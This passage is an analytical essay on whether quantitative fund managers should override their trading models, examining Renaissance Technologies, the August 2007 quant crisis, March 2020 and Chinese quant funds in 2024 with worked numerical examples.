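In the best-known response, Goldman announced on 13 August that it and several outside investors would put $3 billion into its Global Equity Opportunities fund, $2 billion of it from the bank. The fund also lowered its leverage. New capital reduces leverage without any trading. For example, if a fund has $70 million of capital and $560 million of positions, another $70 million of capital cuts its leverage from 8:1 to 4:1. To the extent that Goldman relied on new capital, it did not override its model. LTCM's partners had also tried to raise capital in August 1998, but they had no parent company to provide it.

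Any positions Goldman's managers closed out of alarm would count as overrides, while a permanent reduction in the leverage target would be closer to a model revision. The simulated strategy at 8:1 leverage was down about 24 percent on Thursday evening but less than 6 percent by Friday evening. Goldman's fund lost over 30 percent over the week, which suggests that it may have cut positions before the rebound. It could also have held stocks that fell further or recovered more slowly than those in the simulation.

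AQR's conduct is harder to classify. Its co-founder Cliff Asness blamed other funds' deleveraging for the losses, and Time magazine quotes him citing "the very size of the moves" as evidence against ordinary bad stock picking. In AQR's *The August of Our Discontent* (2007), he maintains that cheap companies with good earnings and improving prices will continue to do better than their opposites. He also said that rumours of continuing heavy losses at AQR after the crisis were the exact opposite of the truth. This implies that AQR kept a substantial portfolio through the rebound, but it could still have cut positions earlier in the week. Such a cut would have been an override unless a lender or a prior rule required it. Asness had clients to reassure, so his confidence in the models is not independent evidence that they were sound.

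Process Driven Trading, a group inside Morgan Stanley that traded the bank's own money by computer, also lost heavily. It had no outside clients who could withdraw, but the bank could take capital away. Any reduction in the group's positions would have been an override if its head chose it, but a forced sale if the bank had withdrawn capital. The size of the loss does not show which happened.

The same is true of Highbridge and Tykhe. One of Highbridge's two funds had lost more than three times as much as the other by the same evening, but the difference could come from leverage, different holdings or a decision to reduce positions in only one of them, so the losses alone say little about what the managers did. Kane and Enos attribute the crisis to panic and simultaneous selling but do not mention whether they reduced their own positions.

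Some of the selling was probably automatic. Aaron Brown, AQR's chief risk officer at the time, describes in Bloomberg's *How the Next Quant Fund Crisis Will Unfold* (2017) how funds reduced positions, which raised volatility and led to further reductions. Where a program tied position sizes to volatility, it made those reductions automatically and sold near the bottom. A fund could therefore have followed its rules exactly that week and still missed part of Friday's rebound.

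### Whether holding on was luck

One manager told Fabozzi and colleagues that an overlay that summer would have been disastrous. Friday's rebound supports that view, as does the fact that an analyst looking for news about the falling companies would have found none. Kane and Enos describe traditional managers watching a seemingly random collection of stocks plunge or soar. Because press reports connected the moves to quantitative funds, these managers saw no need to act at once. They stepped in only after two days, when prices had become too attractive to ignore.

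The funds that held on did not know when the selling would stop. Khandani and Lo offer two possible explanations for Friday's rebound: either the liquidation was complete, or investors with fresh capital noticed the bargains and bought. A fund that kept its positions on Thursday night controlled neither. If the liquidating portfolio had been twice as large, holding on could have ended in a forced sale on Friday, and selling everything earlier would now look like the better decision.

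The luck was mostly in how soon prices recovered. If forced selling had caused the losses, prices were likely to recover eventually, because stocks attract more buyers as they get cheaper. Khandani and Lo think the recovery came quickly because most of the positions were in exchange-traded shares, so everyone could see how far prices had moved. LTCM's trades were much harder to buy and value, and one of its best-known bets didn't pay off until 2001. A manager who understood this in August 2007 had good reason to expect a rebound but couldn't have predicted that it would come on Friday.

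Waiting also depended on whether a fund's lenders allowed it. Khandani and Lo mention both "fortitude" and credit lines in describing who could stay in. Participants in Fabozzi and colleagues' study admitted that the amount of leverage in the market had surprised them, and 68 percent agreed that risk models could not predict such events, according to IPE, a European pensions magazine. Many managers may therefore have been unable to judge how close their competitors were to being forced out, which they needed to know on Thursday evening.

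The case for overriding is stronger earlier in the week, or earlier in the summer. A person who recognised a liquidation on Monday afternoon could have avoided most of the damage by cutting positions then and buying them back on Thursday night. Kane and Enos claim that by Friday morning, once European markets had strengthened and US trading had opened flat, it was clear that the worst had passed. But they were writing five months later, and a manager who waited for that signal would have had to rebuild a portfolio of hundreds of stocks while prices were already recovering.

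### Withdrawals and closures

Clients could not react as fast as lenders. Brown points out in the Bloomberg column that hedge funds did not have to report losses until the end of the month, and that most investors could not withdraw until the end of the year. This delay gave managers time to recover, and it spread out the forced sales that followed. Khandani and Lo find signs in trading volumes that funds kept unwinding similar portfolios until late 2007.

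According to Brown, investors withdrew almost two-thirds of the money in quantitative stock funds over the 18 months after August 2007, and about a quarter of the funds eventually closed, mostly a year or more later. He attributes this only partly to the August losses. During the wider financial crisis, investors who had lost money elsewhere sold whatever they could sell easily, and some smaller funds then no longer earned enough to cover their costs.

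Goldman's Global Alpha fund, which traded in many markets besides shares, was down 26 percent for the year by mid-August and 38 percent by December, so it lost about another 16 percent of its value after the rebound. Its assets fell from $12 billion at the start of 2007 to $2.5 billion by mid-2008, and Goldman closed it in 2011. Brown considers it a special case because it was still large enough to be profitable when it closed.

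Fabozzi and colleagues cite figures from the data firm Lipper showing that 57 quantitative funds that held both long and short positions in shares returned 0.95 percent in 2007, compared with 6.11 percent for similar funds that did not rely on models. In 2006, the quantitative funds had been ahead by almost 2 percentage points. Khandani and Lo observe that investors who cut their risk during August suffered most, while many with longer horizons made money over the full month.

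That pattern suggests that keeping positions was the better choice, but it may partly reflect which funds were able to keep them. A fund with low leverage and patient clients could have kept its positions more easily and would also have lost less to begin with. Brown's estimate that a quarter of the funds closed does not distinguish between funds that overrode their models, funds that followed them, and funds whose lenders made the decision.

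## Renaissance Technologies' rule against overrides and its exceptions

Renaissance Technologies is the firm people most often cite for never overriding its models. Jim Simons, a mathematician and former codebreaker, founded it and ran it until the end of 2009. *Simons at Renaissance Cracks Code, Doubling Assets* (Teitelbaum, 2007) reports that its best-known fund, Medallion, returned 38.5 percent a year after fees from the end of 1989 through 2006. Simons described the rule against overrides as absolute, but he and his colleagues broke it several times, including in August 2007.

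### The rule and the reasons for it

Simons explained the rule in a 2010 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which the investment firm Alpha Architect (2013) transcribed in part. He said that some firms say they have models but use them only to advise a trader, who takes the advice if he likes it. Simons didn't consider this science, because nobody can back-test a trader's reactions to the advice. He said a firm that trades on models should "slavishly use the models", however smart or dumb their output seems at the time.

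Simons also had a personal reason for relying on models. In his early years as an investor, he traded on judgment with Leonard Baum, another mathematician. By his account they multiplied their investors' money by 12 in two years, which he put down to incredible luck. But he felt like a genius one morning and an idiot the next, and he didn't want to live that way. In a fuller transcript of the talk, *This 1 hour MIT lecture by Jim Simons (Quant King) will teach* (2026), he says the decision to rely entirely on models came in 1988 and the firm had kept to it ever since.

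In 2017, Simons told the New Yorker that the key to his success was that he "never overrode the model", as quoted in Crossing Wall Street's *The New Yorker Profiles Jim Simons*.

Peter Brown, a computer scientist who joined Renaissance in 1993 and later became its chief executive, describes a less strict rule. In Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023), he lists "no interference" among the firm's principles because its staff know how to build large mathematical models but have no insight into economics or markets, and success could tempt them to forget this. He adds that the firm does cut back on rare occasions, when it thinks the model underestimates the risk of something happening in the world. Renaissance's 2020 regulatory brochure lists the same exception first.

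The firm also stopped trading for a while during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when Brown and his colleagues saw absurd prices and long delays in their price feeds. That was closer to oversight than to an override, since they had good reason to doubt the data.

Simons's argument doesn't distinguish between second-guessing forecasts and reducing risk, because a back-test can reproduce neither a manager's opinion about gold nor a manager's fear of a crash. Reading the rule as a ban only on second-guessing forecasts would reconcile his claim with Brown's exception, but his argument doesn't support that reading.

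### Four decisions before 2007

In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), his history of the firm, Wall Street Journal reporter Gregory Zuckerman recounts several departures from the models. The table combines incidents from a reader's notes on the book, Novel Investor's *The Man Who Solved the Market by Gregory Zuckerman*, with Teitelbaum's reporting.

| Year | Decision | Category | What followed |
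|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | James Ax buys interest-rate futures against the model | Override | A double-digit return for the year |
| 1989 | Simons stops trading after a drawdown of about 30% | Override, then a model revision | A new system, which gained 55.9% in 1990 |
| 1990 | Simons wants to buy gold and Elwyn Berlekamp refuses | Refused override | The system trades on unchanged |
| 2000 | The firm switches off a losing momentum strategy | Model revision, if the change lasted | Gains resume, and the year ends up 98.5% |

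Ax, a prize-winning number theorist, ran the trading operation that became Medallion. In 1987 he bought Eurodollar futures, which gain $2,500 per contract if short-term dollar interest rates fall by one percentage point. Rates fell after the stock-market crash that October, and Novel Investor credits the trade with helping the firm avoid the crash. It is the only one of these interventions that added a position instead of reducing risk. The trade didn't break Simons's rule, because he adopted it a year later. A single successful trade cannot show whether Ax had foresight or luck.

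Two years later, Ax was the one who wanted to follow the model. By April 1989, losses from the peak had reached about 30 percent. Teitelbaum reports that Ax's models allowed for a drawdown of that size and that he pushed to keep trading, while Simons wanted to stop and find out what was wrong. Both men talked to their lawyers and Ax threatened to sue, but Simons overruled him and Ax left. Berlekamp, a game theorist at the University of California, Berkeley, then spent six months overhauling the system with Simons and two others.

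According to Simons's dating, the firm already relied entirely on models when he stopped this one. The 1990 gain doesn't prove that he was right to stop it, because nobody has published what the old system would have earned. Still, his decision fits his reasoning better than Ax's trade does. Simons replaced the model's choices with his own only briefly, and he used the pause to build another model that the firm could test on past data before trading with it.

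The following year, the price of gold jumped after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and Simons wanted to override the system and buy, according to Novel Investor. In *Market Renaissance*, an extract from the book, Zuckerman writes that Simons repeatedly called Berlekamp, once to ask whether he had seen the price of gold. Berlekamp said that he had, and that they didn't need to adjust the system. Simons dropped the matter.

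These accounts don't give the size or date of the purchase Simons had in mind, so it is unknown whether refusing it helped or hurt the fund. The rule held because Berlekamp was willing to say no to the firm's founder. But the calls exasperated him, and he left soon afterwards. Simons told a friend that he would run the fund himself.

In March 2000, Medallion held large positions in internet shares as their prices began to collapse. One of its strategies was to buy shares that had risen the previous week. Brown recalls that the head of risk control came to him beforehand, worried about the size of the positions. Brown told him not to worry because "the computer knew what it was doing". The fund then lost heavily three days in a row, and Brown worked through two nights trying to understand why. He later offered to resign, but Simons told him the experience had made him more valuable.

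Brown first decided to leave the model alone, and he admits he had not appreciated the risk. He doesn't mention switching off the momentum strategy, but according to Novel Investor, Medallion began making gains again once the firm switched it off.

Whether that was a model revision or an override depends on whether the strategy stayed off. A 2016 Bloomberg profile, republished by Fin24, is consistent with either, because it describes Renaissance as usually keeping signals that have stopped working in case they recover. The 98.5 percent gain doesn't show whether the decision was right, since Medallion's other strategies could have produced it.

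### What happened in August 2007

Insiders told Bloomberg that the sell-off by quantitative funds in August 2007 cost Medallion almost $1 billion, around a fifth of the fund, within days. Teitelbaum puts the fund's assets at about $6 billion on 1 July, which would make the loss closer to a sixth.

The 8.7 percent loss that a press column attributed to Medallion probably belongs to another fund. Renaissance had disclosed the loss to investors, but by 2005 the firm had returned nearly all outside money in Medallion. The Reuters story *Renaissance hedge fund down 7 percent* quotes a letter the firm sent to investors that week and calls Medallion Simons's "other fund". The letter most likely came from Renaissance Institutional Equities, a much larger fund for outsiders that held its positions for months or longer.

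Accounts conflict on what the executives did next. Bloomberg reports that they feared continued chaos would wipe out the fund and were preparing to sell, "on the verge of capitulating", when the market rebounded. They learned not to interfere with the models, according to Bloomberg. In Novel Investor's summary of Zuckerman's book, Simons overrode the model to reduce exposure. The CFA Institute's *Book Review* (2020), drawing on the book, also reports that Simons overrode his system with "panicked sales" at least once, but gives no date.

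Brown has since said that he was flying home from holiday when the losses began, and that he took a taxi straight from the airport to the office. He found Simons with Robert Mercer, who ran the firm's trading with Brown, and Paul Broder, the head of risk control. Simons was scared and wanted to cut positions sharply. Broder also wanted to cut them, and Mercer was not against it.

Brown argued that the firm should hold its positions or even add to them. The model was predicting larger gains than he had ever seen, and he believed that other funds were dumping similar positions and driving prices to ridiculous levels. He was outnumbered "three against one", so the firm kept cutting its positions, but more slowly because of his objections. Prices then rebounded sharply.

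Brown's account supports Zuckerman's report that the firm cut its positions and contradicts Bloomberg's. Brown was in the room and had little reason to invent an override at a firm known for avoiding them. Bloomberg drew on more than two dozen interviews with people who knew the executives, had worked with them or had competed against them, but Renaissance declined to comment. But Brown was speaking sixteen years later, and in his account he is the one person who foresaw the rebound. He is therefore a better source on whether the firm sold than on how the argument went.

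The two versions may be closer than they look. If Simons wanted a severe cut while the firm was making a gradual one, the executives could have been about to make the severe cut when prices turned. Someone who heard the story later might remember only that they had nearly given in. But Bloomberg reported that they were preparing to *begin* selling, which doesn't fit Brown's recollection.

None of these accounts gives the size of the cut, and Brown does not say when the firm began selling or when it rebuilt its positions. It is also unclear whether the cut applied to Medallion, to the outside investors' fund or to both. Brown says only "we", and Novel Investor's notes mention severe losses at "both funds" just before the override without specifying which portfolio was cut.

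It's also unclear how much of the selling was an override. Zuckerman reports that Renaissance's system tended to reduce positions automatically when a strategy was failing or volatility surged. Brown's phrase "continued cutting back" implies that sales were under way before he joined the argument. Some of those sales may have been automatic, with the executives' decision adding to them.

### Whether Brown had the better argument

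The model's enormous predictions were weaker evidence of a coming rebound than they might seem. A strategy that bets on prices reversing will usually predict a larger gain the further prices move against it. If a stock that the model considers worth $100 falls to $95, the predicted gain is about 5 percent. If it falls to $80, the predicted gain is 25 percent, whether the market has mispriced the stock or the model's estimate of $100 is wrong. Record predictions could therefore appear just before a rebound or because the model had stopped working.

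Brown's diagnosis of the selling was better evidence because it explained why so many prices were moving against the model at once. Khandani and Lo later reached a similar conclusion from trading records. But Brown could not have known how much the other funds still had to sell, and Medallion had to survive until they finished.

Simons had another explanation for Brown's confidence. When Simons was about to retire, Brown, his successor, asked whether he worried that someone so aggressive might ruin the firm. Simons replied that Brown had been aggressive only because he knew Simons was determined to reduce risk. If that was true, Brown might have argued for reducing risk himself had the final decision been his.

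Medallion also belonged almost entirely to the firm's staff, so Simons had no outside clients to satisfy, and the fund's managers weren't protecting their fees at someone else's expense. But many of them had much of their own wealth in the fund, so it could be reasonable for them to give up some expected profit to avoid ruin, even if an outside investor with a small share would have preferred to keep the positions.

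### Why Medallion's returns do not settle the matter

Medallion gained 3.9 percent in August 2007, by Teitelbaum's figures, and 85.9 percent for the full year, by Bloomberg's. Both returns are impressive after such a loss, but neither shows whether cutting positions helped or hurt, because nobody has published what Medallion would have earned if it had followed its model.

If Medallion was down 20 percent for the month at its lowest point, it had to gain about 30 percent from there to finish up 3.9 percent. If it held only three-quarters of the model's positions during the recovery, the full positions would have gained roughly 40 percent.

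The same reported return could mean that the override hurt or helped, depending on when the cut came. If it came too late to avoid any losses, a fund that made no cut would also have been down 20 percent at the low and would have ended the month up 12 percent, so the override reduced the return by about 8 percentage points. If the cut came early enough to limit losses, the uncut fund might have been down 27 percent at the low and ended the month up only about 2 percent, so the override added almost 2 points.

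The annual figure is even less informative. If fees are treated the same way in both figures, Medallion earned about 79 percent over the eleven months other than August. A fund that profitable could have made a costly mistake in August and still had an excellent year.

Novel Investor says that Simons's overrides of the model worked out each time, and asks whether this was luck or skill. In doing so, it assumes that the overrides helped. The firm survived and prospered in 2007, but Brown says it was selling just before a rebound that he considered an incredible opportunity to make money.

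Bloomberg and Brown also drew different lessons. Bloomberg's was to leave the models alone. *The Billion-Dollar Lesson*, a Reformed Broker blog post about the profile, recommends the same to ordinary investors but concedes that a leveraged fund also has to think about its survival. Brown's lesson was to keep enough money in reserve "to just hang on". By October 2008 Renaissance had larger reserves, and he recalls feeling secure about the firm's own positions, but not about the banks and brokers holding its money.

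### Options that could end before the rebound

Medallion held some of its shares through a form of barrier option, a contract that could end before prices rebounded. This gave the fund a reason to cut its positions even if prices were sure to recover. Renaissance executives described the contracts to a US Senate subcommittee in 2014.

Medallion began using these options in the early 2000s. As Novel Investor explains, a bank held a basket of shares, and Medallion's computers sent the bank instructions on what to hold and how to trade it, sometimes every second. After a year or so, Medallion exercised the option and collected the basket's returns minus costs. If the basket did badly, Medallion could lose only its premium, and the bank bore any further loss. If the basket fell to a set level, called the barrier, the option ended automatically, and Medallion had no claim on any later recovery.

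The barrier mattered because the options were highly leveraged. According to Institutional Investor's *The Secret to Medallion's Returns*, the subcommittee found that Renaissance could borrow $17 for every dollar it invested. Bloomberg's profile, citing US Department of Labor filings, puts leverage in the equities business much lower, at four to five times its capital. The two figures may measure different things, since a fund can keep much of its capital outside its option contracts.

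Suppose Medallion pays a premium of $100 million and the bank adds $1.7 billion, which buys a $1.8 billion basket. The option ends if the basket's value falls to $1.71 billion, and Medallion then gets back the remaining $10 million of its premium. After a bad week the basket is worth $1.75 billion, so Medallion's stake is down to $50 million. The manager is sure that prices will end up about 3 percent higher. They may rise directly, or first fall another 2.5 percent and then gain 6 percent.

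The table shows Medallion's stake at the end, ignoring trading costs and interest.

| Choice | Direct rise of 3% | Fall of 2.5%, then gain of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the full basket, with the barrier | $102.5 million | $10 million |
| Hold the full basket, without a barrier | $102.5 million | $108.6 million |
| Sell half the basket, with the barrier | $76.3 million | $79.3 million |

If Medallion holds the full basket, the further fall breaches the barrier and the option ends just before the recovery. If Medallion has sold half the shares and kept the proceeds in the account, the same fall costs about $22 million and the option survives. Selling half therefore has the higher expected result unless the chance of a direct rise exceeds about 73 percent. Without the barrier, holding the full basket is better on either path.

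In that situation, Simons could have been right to cut even if Brown was right that prices would recover. The argument works best for a moderate fall followed by a rebound, which is roughly what happened in August 2007. In a crash of 10 percent, the option would end even if Medallion had already sold half the basket, so the sale would save nothing. Such a crash would also threaten Medallion less, because the bank would bear the losses beyond the premium.

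A fund with spare capital could also buy the same shares again at the lower prices after the option ended, although it would have to do so during the crisis and probably with less leverage. This is another reason to keep the reserve that Brown recommends.

No published account of August 2007 discussed here links the options to the decision to cut. Brown doesn't mention them when he describes the argument in his office, and neither do Bloomberg's insiders. We can't tell whether any of the options came close to ending that week without knowing where the barriers were and how far the baskets had fallen. Bloomberg reported that the executives feared for the fund's survival, which would fit a concern about barriers, but ordinary leverage could also have caused that fear.

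## March 2020 and the market shocks since

No bad news about companies explained the losses of August 2007, but in March 2020 the bad news was widely reported. Governments were closing shops, factories and borders, and company accounts would not show the damage for months. If people can improve on a model by knowing something missing from its data, they had a good opportunity to do so in March 2020.

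### News ahead of the data

Suppose a cruise company owes $1 billion and earned $500 million last year, so its debt is twice its earnings. Its ships stop sailing in March, and an analyst cuts the earnings forecast to $100 million, which makes the debt ten times earnings. A model that takes earnings from the latest published accounts will keep using a ratio of two until new accounts appear. If the price of the company's bonds has fallen by a third, the model may well rank them as a bargain.

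The analyst knows things the accounts don't yet show, but the price may already reflect them. Other investors have read the same news, which is why the bonds fell. A manager who cut positions in March only because the news was terrible was reacting to information already in the price. To gain from the cut, the manager had to expect a worse outcome than other investors did.

Some evidence suggests that people reacted faster than models. In Bloomberg's *After Quant Bust 2020 Comes a Reckoning for Stock Math Wizzes* (2020), Joseph Mezrich, a strategist at the broker Nomura Instinet, suggested that traditional investors had beaten quantitative ones because they adapted more quickly. He judged this by how far each group had moved away from its benchmark, the index that investors compare it with. That measure shows how much a fund changed but not whether the change helped.

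Reading the news would have helped market-neutral funds less. Kakushadze (2020) explains in *Quant Bust 2020* that many of these funds bet that price gaps between similar companies will close. In March, investors sold huge amounts of index funds and futures. Different indexes hold companies in different proportions, so the selling hit similar companies unequally and kept pushing their prices apart.

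Kakushadze estimates that US shares lost roughly $12 trillion in value. Equity market-neutral hedge funds had managed about $76 billion at the end of 2019, far too little to push prices back into line. In August 2007 the sellers had mostly been other quantitative funds, and prices recovered within days. That recovery was therefore a doubtful precedent for managers who held on in March 2020.

### Who stepped in

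In the clearest named case, Jeffrey Rosenberg, a manager in BlackRock's systematic bond team, gave less weight to signals based on company accounts because the figures predated the virus, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Quants Get Schooled After Liquidity Storm Upends Trading* (2020).

Suppose a model scores the cruise company's bond at +2 on the company's accounts and −2 on the bond's recent price, and weights the two equally. The total is zero, so the fund does nothing. Now suppose a manager thinks the accounts are out of date, and cuts their weight to 20 percent and raises the price's weight to 80 percent. The total becomes −1.2 and the fund sells, although the manager has given no opinion about this particular bond.

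Rosenberg's change was an override if he restored the old weights once companies had published new accounts, and a model revision if he didn't. In April, one fund he managed was narrowly ahead of its benchmark. Another had gained 2.4 percent since January, beating most of its peers but not its benchmark. Neither figure isolates the effect of the new weights.

When trading becomes expensive, his team's model also requires a stronger signal before it trades. It makes a trade expected to earn 0.5 percent if the cost is 0.2 percent, but not if the cost rises to 1 percent. Rosenberg said this drove trading "way, way down" in March, and nobody had to intervene.

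Patrick Houweling, who ran a systematic credit fund at the Dutch asset manager Robeco, told Bloomberg that staff had some discretion over whether to make a trade or postpone it. Robeco needed days or even weeks to rebalance its portfolios, much longer than usual. Staff were partly checking the model, since often nobody would trade at its prices. But until a postponed sale is made, a fund holds a different portfolio from the one its model specifies.

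Delay happened to help funds trying to sell. The extra yield on US investment-grade bonds over Treasuries peaked at 3.7 percentage points in March and fell to 2.1 by the time of the article. A bond whose price moves 7 percent for each point of yield would have gained about 11 percent as a result, if Treasury yields stayed the same. A fund that postponed buying would have missed that gain. Houweling's fund beat its benchmark and most rivals, which Bloomberg attributes to its defensive holdings rather than the timing of its trades.

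APG, which manages Dutch pension money, had a system that let people override its models. Gerben de Zwart, its managing director for quantitative strategies, told Bloomberg that this had helped the firm respond more quickly and stopped portfolio managers from hiding behind the models. He gave no example of an override and no figure for what the overrides earned or lost. If APG's managers regularly adjust the models' output, the system is closer to a routine overlay than to a crisis override.

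Mathieu Guillemet, who headed a group of multi-asset strategies at HSBC's asset manager, told Bloomberg that one fund had cut its risk target by 30 percent by early March after short-term indicators worsened. The cut was an override only if his team chose the new target, rather than a program applying a coded rule. The round figure suggests a human decision, but a rule could also have specified it. Guillemet's account is consistent with both explanations, so the cut cannot count as a documented override.

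The fund was up 2 percent for the year when Bloomberg wrote about it, and the article credits the cut with helping. The cut helped only if the full portfolio would have lost money after early March. It came before the worst of the fall in share prices, while selling was still fairly cheap.

*Back to school*, an article on Risk.net, describes how BlackRock's systematic equity team drew on the events of 2007 when it switched from strategic to tactical decisions at the start of the pandemic. Jeff Shen, a member of the team, had watched funds in 2007 make a "mad rush" out of positions they shared. Becoming more tactical could mean overruling the models or relying on faster signals within them, so this description alone doesn't establish an override.

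Elsewhere, people limited their role to overseeing the models. Arup Datta, who headed a quantitative equity team at Mackenzie Investments, told Funds Europe that human intervention would stop his strategy from buying shares that scored well in the model but that a person would sensibly avoid. One example is a cruise line that seems cheap on the previous year's earnings.

The trend follower AlphaSimplex let its self-adapting models handle the response. Kathryn Kaminski, its chief research strategist and co-author of the stop-loss study discussed earlier, said speed was the main danger. US shares fell nearly 34 percent in 23 days, according to *How adaptive models got AlphaSimplex through the Covid crisis*, and the firm's system sped up its move from shares into commodities and bonds.

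One way to build such a model is to have it use a shorter price history when prices start moving faster. Suppose an index has climbed by 0.1 points a day for 200 days to reach 100, and then falls by 1 point a day. A rule that sells when the price drops below its 20-day average sells on the first day of the fall, at 99. The same rule with a 200-day average sells on the tenth day, at 90. The shorter average would also have sold on many harmless dips in calmer years, so a fund may want to use it only when volatility is high. If a programmer writes that condition in advance, the switch isn't an override, even though the fund trades much as a worried manager would have.

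### Renaissance's hedges in 2020

Renaissance's outside funds had one of the most public failures of 2020. The largest, Renaissance Institutional Equities, aims for a beta of no more than 0.4, meaning that a 10 percent fall in US shares should cause it to lose at most 4 percent. The S&P 500 fell 20 percent in the first quarter, which implied a loss of at most 8 percent, but the fund lost about 14 percent, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Says Quant Models Misfired During March Mayhem*. If the market caused the whole loss, the fund's actual beta was about 0.7, although poor stock selection could account for some of the loss.

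The fund then gained almost 5 percent in April up to the date of the report, which left it about 10 percent down for the year. In a filing on 30 March, Renaissance said that its beta models, which help set the funds' market exposure, had "not performed as expected." The filing was apparently the same regulatory brochure in which the firm reserved the right to intervene.

None of the published accounts describes Renaissance using that right in 2020. Bloomberg's *Renaissance, Two Sigma See Losses as Quant Giants Navigate Chaos* (2020) reports a September letter in which the firm told clients that the funds had been underhedged during the March collapse and overhedged during the rebound from April to June, because the models had "overcompensated." Renaissance had little to gain from blaming its models if manual cuts had instead caused it to miss the rebound, since its reputation rests on those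 models.

This pair of errors can be costly. For example, a fund might own $100 million of shares that move exactly with the market, and short index futures to reduce its exposure. The market then falls 20 percent and rises 20 percent.

| Market exposure | After the fall | After the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 throughout | $92.0 million | $99.4 million |
| 0.7 in the fall, 0.1 in the rise | $86.0 million | $87.7 million |
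| No hedge | $80.0 million | $96.0 million |

The fund with the badly timed hedge ends up with less than the fund that didn't hedge. A frightened manager who sells after a fall and waits too long to buy back produces the same pattern. By Renaissance's account, its models produced this pattern without human intervention. A person could have improved the result by adding to the hedge in late February or reducing it in April, but would have had to be right about the market both times to get the full benefit.

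By the end of October, Renaissance's long-biased fund, apparently the same one, was down about 20 percent, even though share prices had recovered. The firm assigned more staff to the problem and told clients that fixing it was its highest priority. Its stated remedy was therefore to research and revise the models.

### Human-run and systematic funds in 2020

Funds run by people did much better than systematic ones in 2020, at least among the best-known funds, according to the November article on Renaissance and Two Sigma and Bloomberg's *Human-Run Hedge Funds Trounce Quants in Covid Year* (2020).

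| Fund | Type | Return | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance, market-neutral | Systematic | −27% | To October |
| Renaissance, global equities | Systematic | −25% | To October |
| Two Sigma, absolute-return macro | Systematic | −23% | To October |
| Two Sigma Spectrum | Systematic | +5% | To mid-November |
| High-Flyer flagship (China) | Systematic | +60% | To November |
| Caxton Associates | Human-run | +36% | To November |
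| Tiger, Coatue and D1 | Human-run | Over +35% | To late 2020 |
| Odey European | Human-run | Almost −30% | To late 2020 |
| Lansdowne flagship | Human-run | −23% | First half, then closed |

The human-run funds in the table had no models to overrule, and most of them held different assets, so their results don't show that systematic funds should have let people overrule their models. Tiger, Coatue and D1 owned technology shares and stakes in private start-ups, both of which soared. A Renaissance manager who had taken control of the market-neutral fund in March would still have had thousands of long and short positions in ordinary listed companies, and no stake in a start-up.

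Results also varied widely within each group. Odey's human stock-pickers missed the rebound, while High-Flyer's models produced excellent returns that year in a market where small investors do most of the trading. The research firm Aurum, which tracks 480 systematic funds, put their average loss at about 1 percent up to October, so the well-known failures were not typical.

The gap between Caxton and Two Sigma therefore provides no evidence about the value of an override. APG could in principle estimate that value from its records of what its models recommended.

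### The short squeeze and the Russian market closure

In January 2021, small investors organising on Reddit bought shares that hedge funds had shorted, such as GameStop. As prices rose, short sellers had to buy the shares back to limit their losses, which pushed prices up further. *The ‘stonks’ market caught the A.I. algorithms off guard, too* (Kahn, 2021) reports that an index of 16 funds that had largely handed their trading to artificial intelligence lost 3.38 percent, its worst month since it began in 2010.

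Most of the 16 funds were flat or slightly down, and a few with double-digit losses accounted for much of the fall. If twelve funds had lost 0.5 percent each and four had lost 12 percent each, the simple average would be a loss of about 3.4 percent. The analyst who compiled the index thought the worst-hit funds might have held smaller US companies. Kahn doesn't report that anyone at these funds intervened.

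Acadian's *Quick Take*, a note from a quantitative asset manager, found no sign that quantitative funds were cutting positions together. The firm had an interest in clearing such funds of blame, but its reasoning is sensible. If many funds had overridden their models and sold similar portfolios, trading volume would probably have been unusually high in the stocks they held in common, as it was in 2007. A single small fund could still have overridden its model unnoticed.

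Human interventions after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 were mostly forced. Sanctions and exchange closures prevented most investors from trading Russian shares. A trend-following model might have been correctly short of those shares, but its manager could neither add to the position nor take the profit. *Ukraine conflict reminds quants that operations matter*, a Risk.net commentary, concludes that such problems "inevitably require human intervention."

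That intervention is operational work, such as removing a market from the program, finding out which positions the law still allows and arranging cash for margin calls. Stopping the model's orders while the exchange is closed isn't really an override, because the orders could not have gone through. Joris Tolenaar of the trend follower Transtrend said this operational work is "not where you win the game" but is where a fund can easily lose.

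According to the same commentary, a back-test run twenty years from now could show a large profit from shorting Russian shares in 2022. This weakens one argument against overrides, because if the back-test includes profits that nobody could have collected, a manager who departed from the model that month would look worse than he or she deserved to.

### Chinese funds in February 2024

The best-documented override since 2007 took place in China and went badly. Many Chinese quantitative funds promise to beat a share index, and by 2023 they did so largely by adding shares in very small companies. An index of the 400 smallest listed companies fell 31 percent in the first five trading days of February 2024, according to Qatar Tribune's *Chinese hedge funds struggle to calm investors amid losses*.

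The selling spread through derivatives. Brokers had sold investors products called snowballs, which pay a high coupon but can lose money if an index falls below a set level. As indexes fell to those levels, brokers sold the index futures they had held as hedges, and futures prices dropped well below the indexes themselves. That made hedging expensive for market-neutral funds. A fund that shorts a future at 98.6 when the index is at 100 loses 1.4 if the index doesn't move before the contract expires. Many funds closed both sides of their portfolios, which meant selling small-company shares.

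Leverage made this worse. In one popular arrangement, a fund put up 20 yuan and a broker 80, giving the fund 5:1 leverage, according to a Chinese press report reposted by Wenxuecity (2024). Some managers said they had seen the danger but trading restrictions prevented them from making large sales.

State-backed investors then stepped in. On 5 February they appear to have bought heavily into funds tracking the CSI 500, an index of medium-sized companies. This buying drew still more money away from the smallest shares. On 8 February they bought funds tracking the CSI 2000, an index of much smaller companies.

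On the afternoon of 7 February, staff at Longqi, a firm in Hangzhou, decided that the market had become too extreme. They narrowed the range of shares the model could choose from and set very tight limits on how far the portfolio could favour traits such as small company size. The next day the median Chinese share rose 7.35 percent, while the larger companies that had been doing well lagged far behind. In a letter to investors on 19 February, Longqi said that its 7 February measures had made it miss much of the rebound, and apologised.

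The letter doesn't give the size of the change, so outsiders can't calculate its full cost. Suppose a fund held only shares that rose by the median of 7.35 percent that day, but had moved 40 percent of its money into larger companies that rose 1 percent. It would have gained about 4.8 percent instead of 7.35. Longqi has no obvious motive to invent a mistake, and its staff had money in the same strategy, so its account is better evidence than most accounts of successful overrides.

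The decision was defensible on the evidence available that afternoon. State money had been going into larger companies for three days, and a portfolio closer to the indexes would have gained if that had continued. But survival was a weaker reason to accept losses in Longqi's long-only funds than in the leveraged ones. No lender was about to close the long-only funds, though client withdrawals or a stop-loss clause in a fund's contract could still have forced sales.

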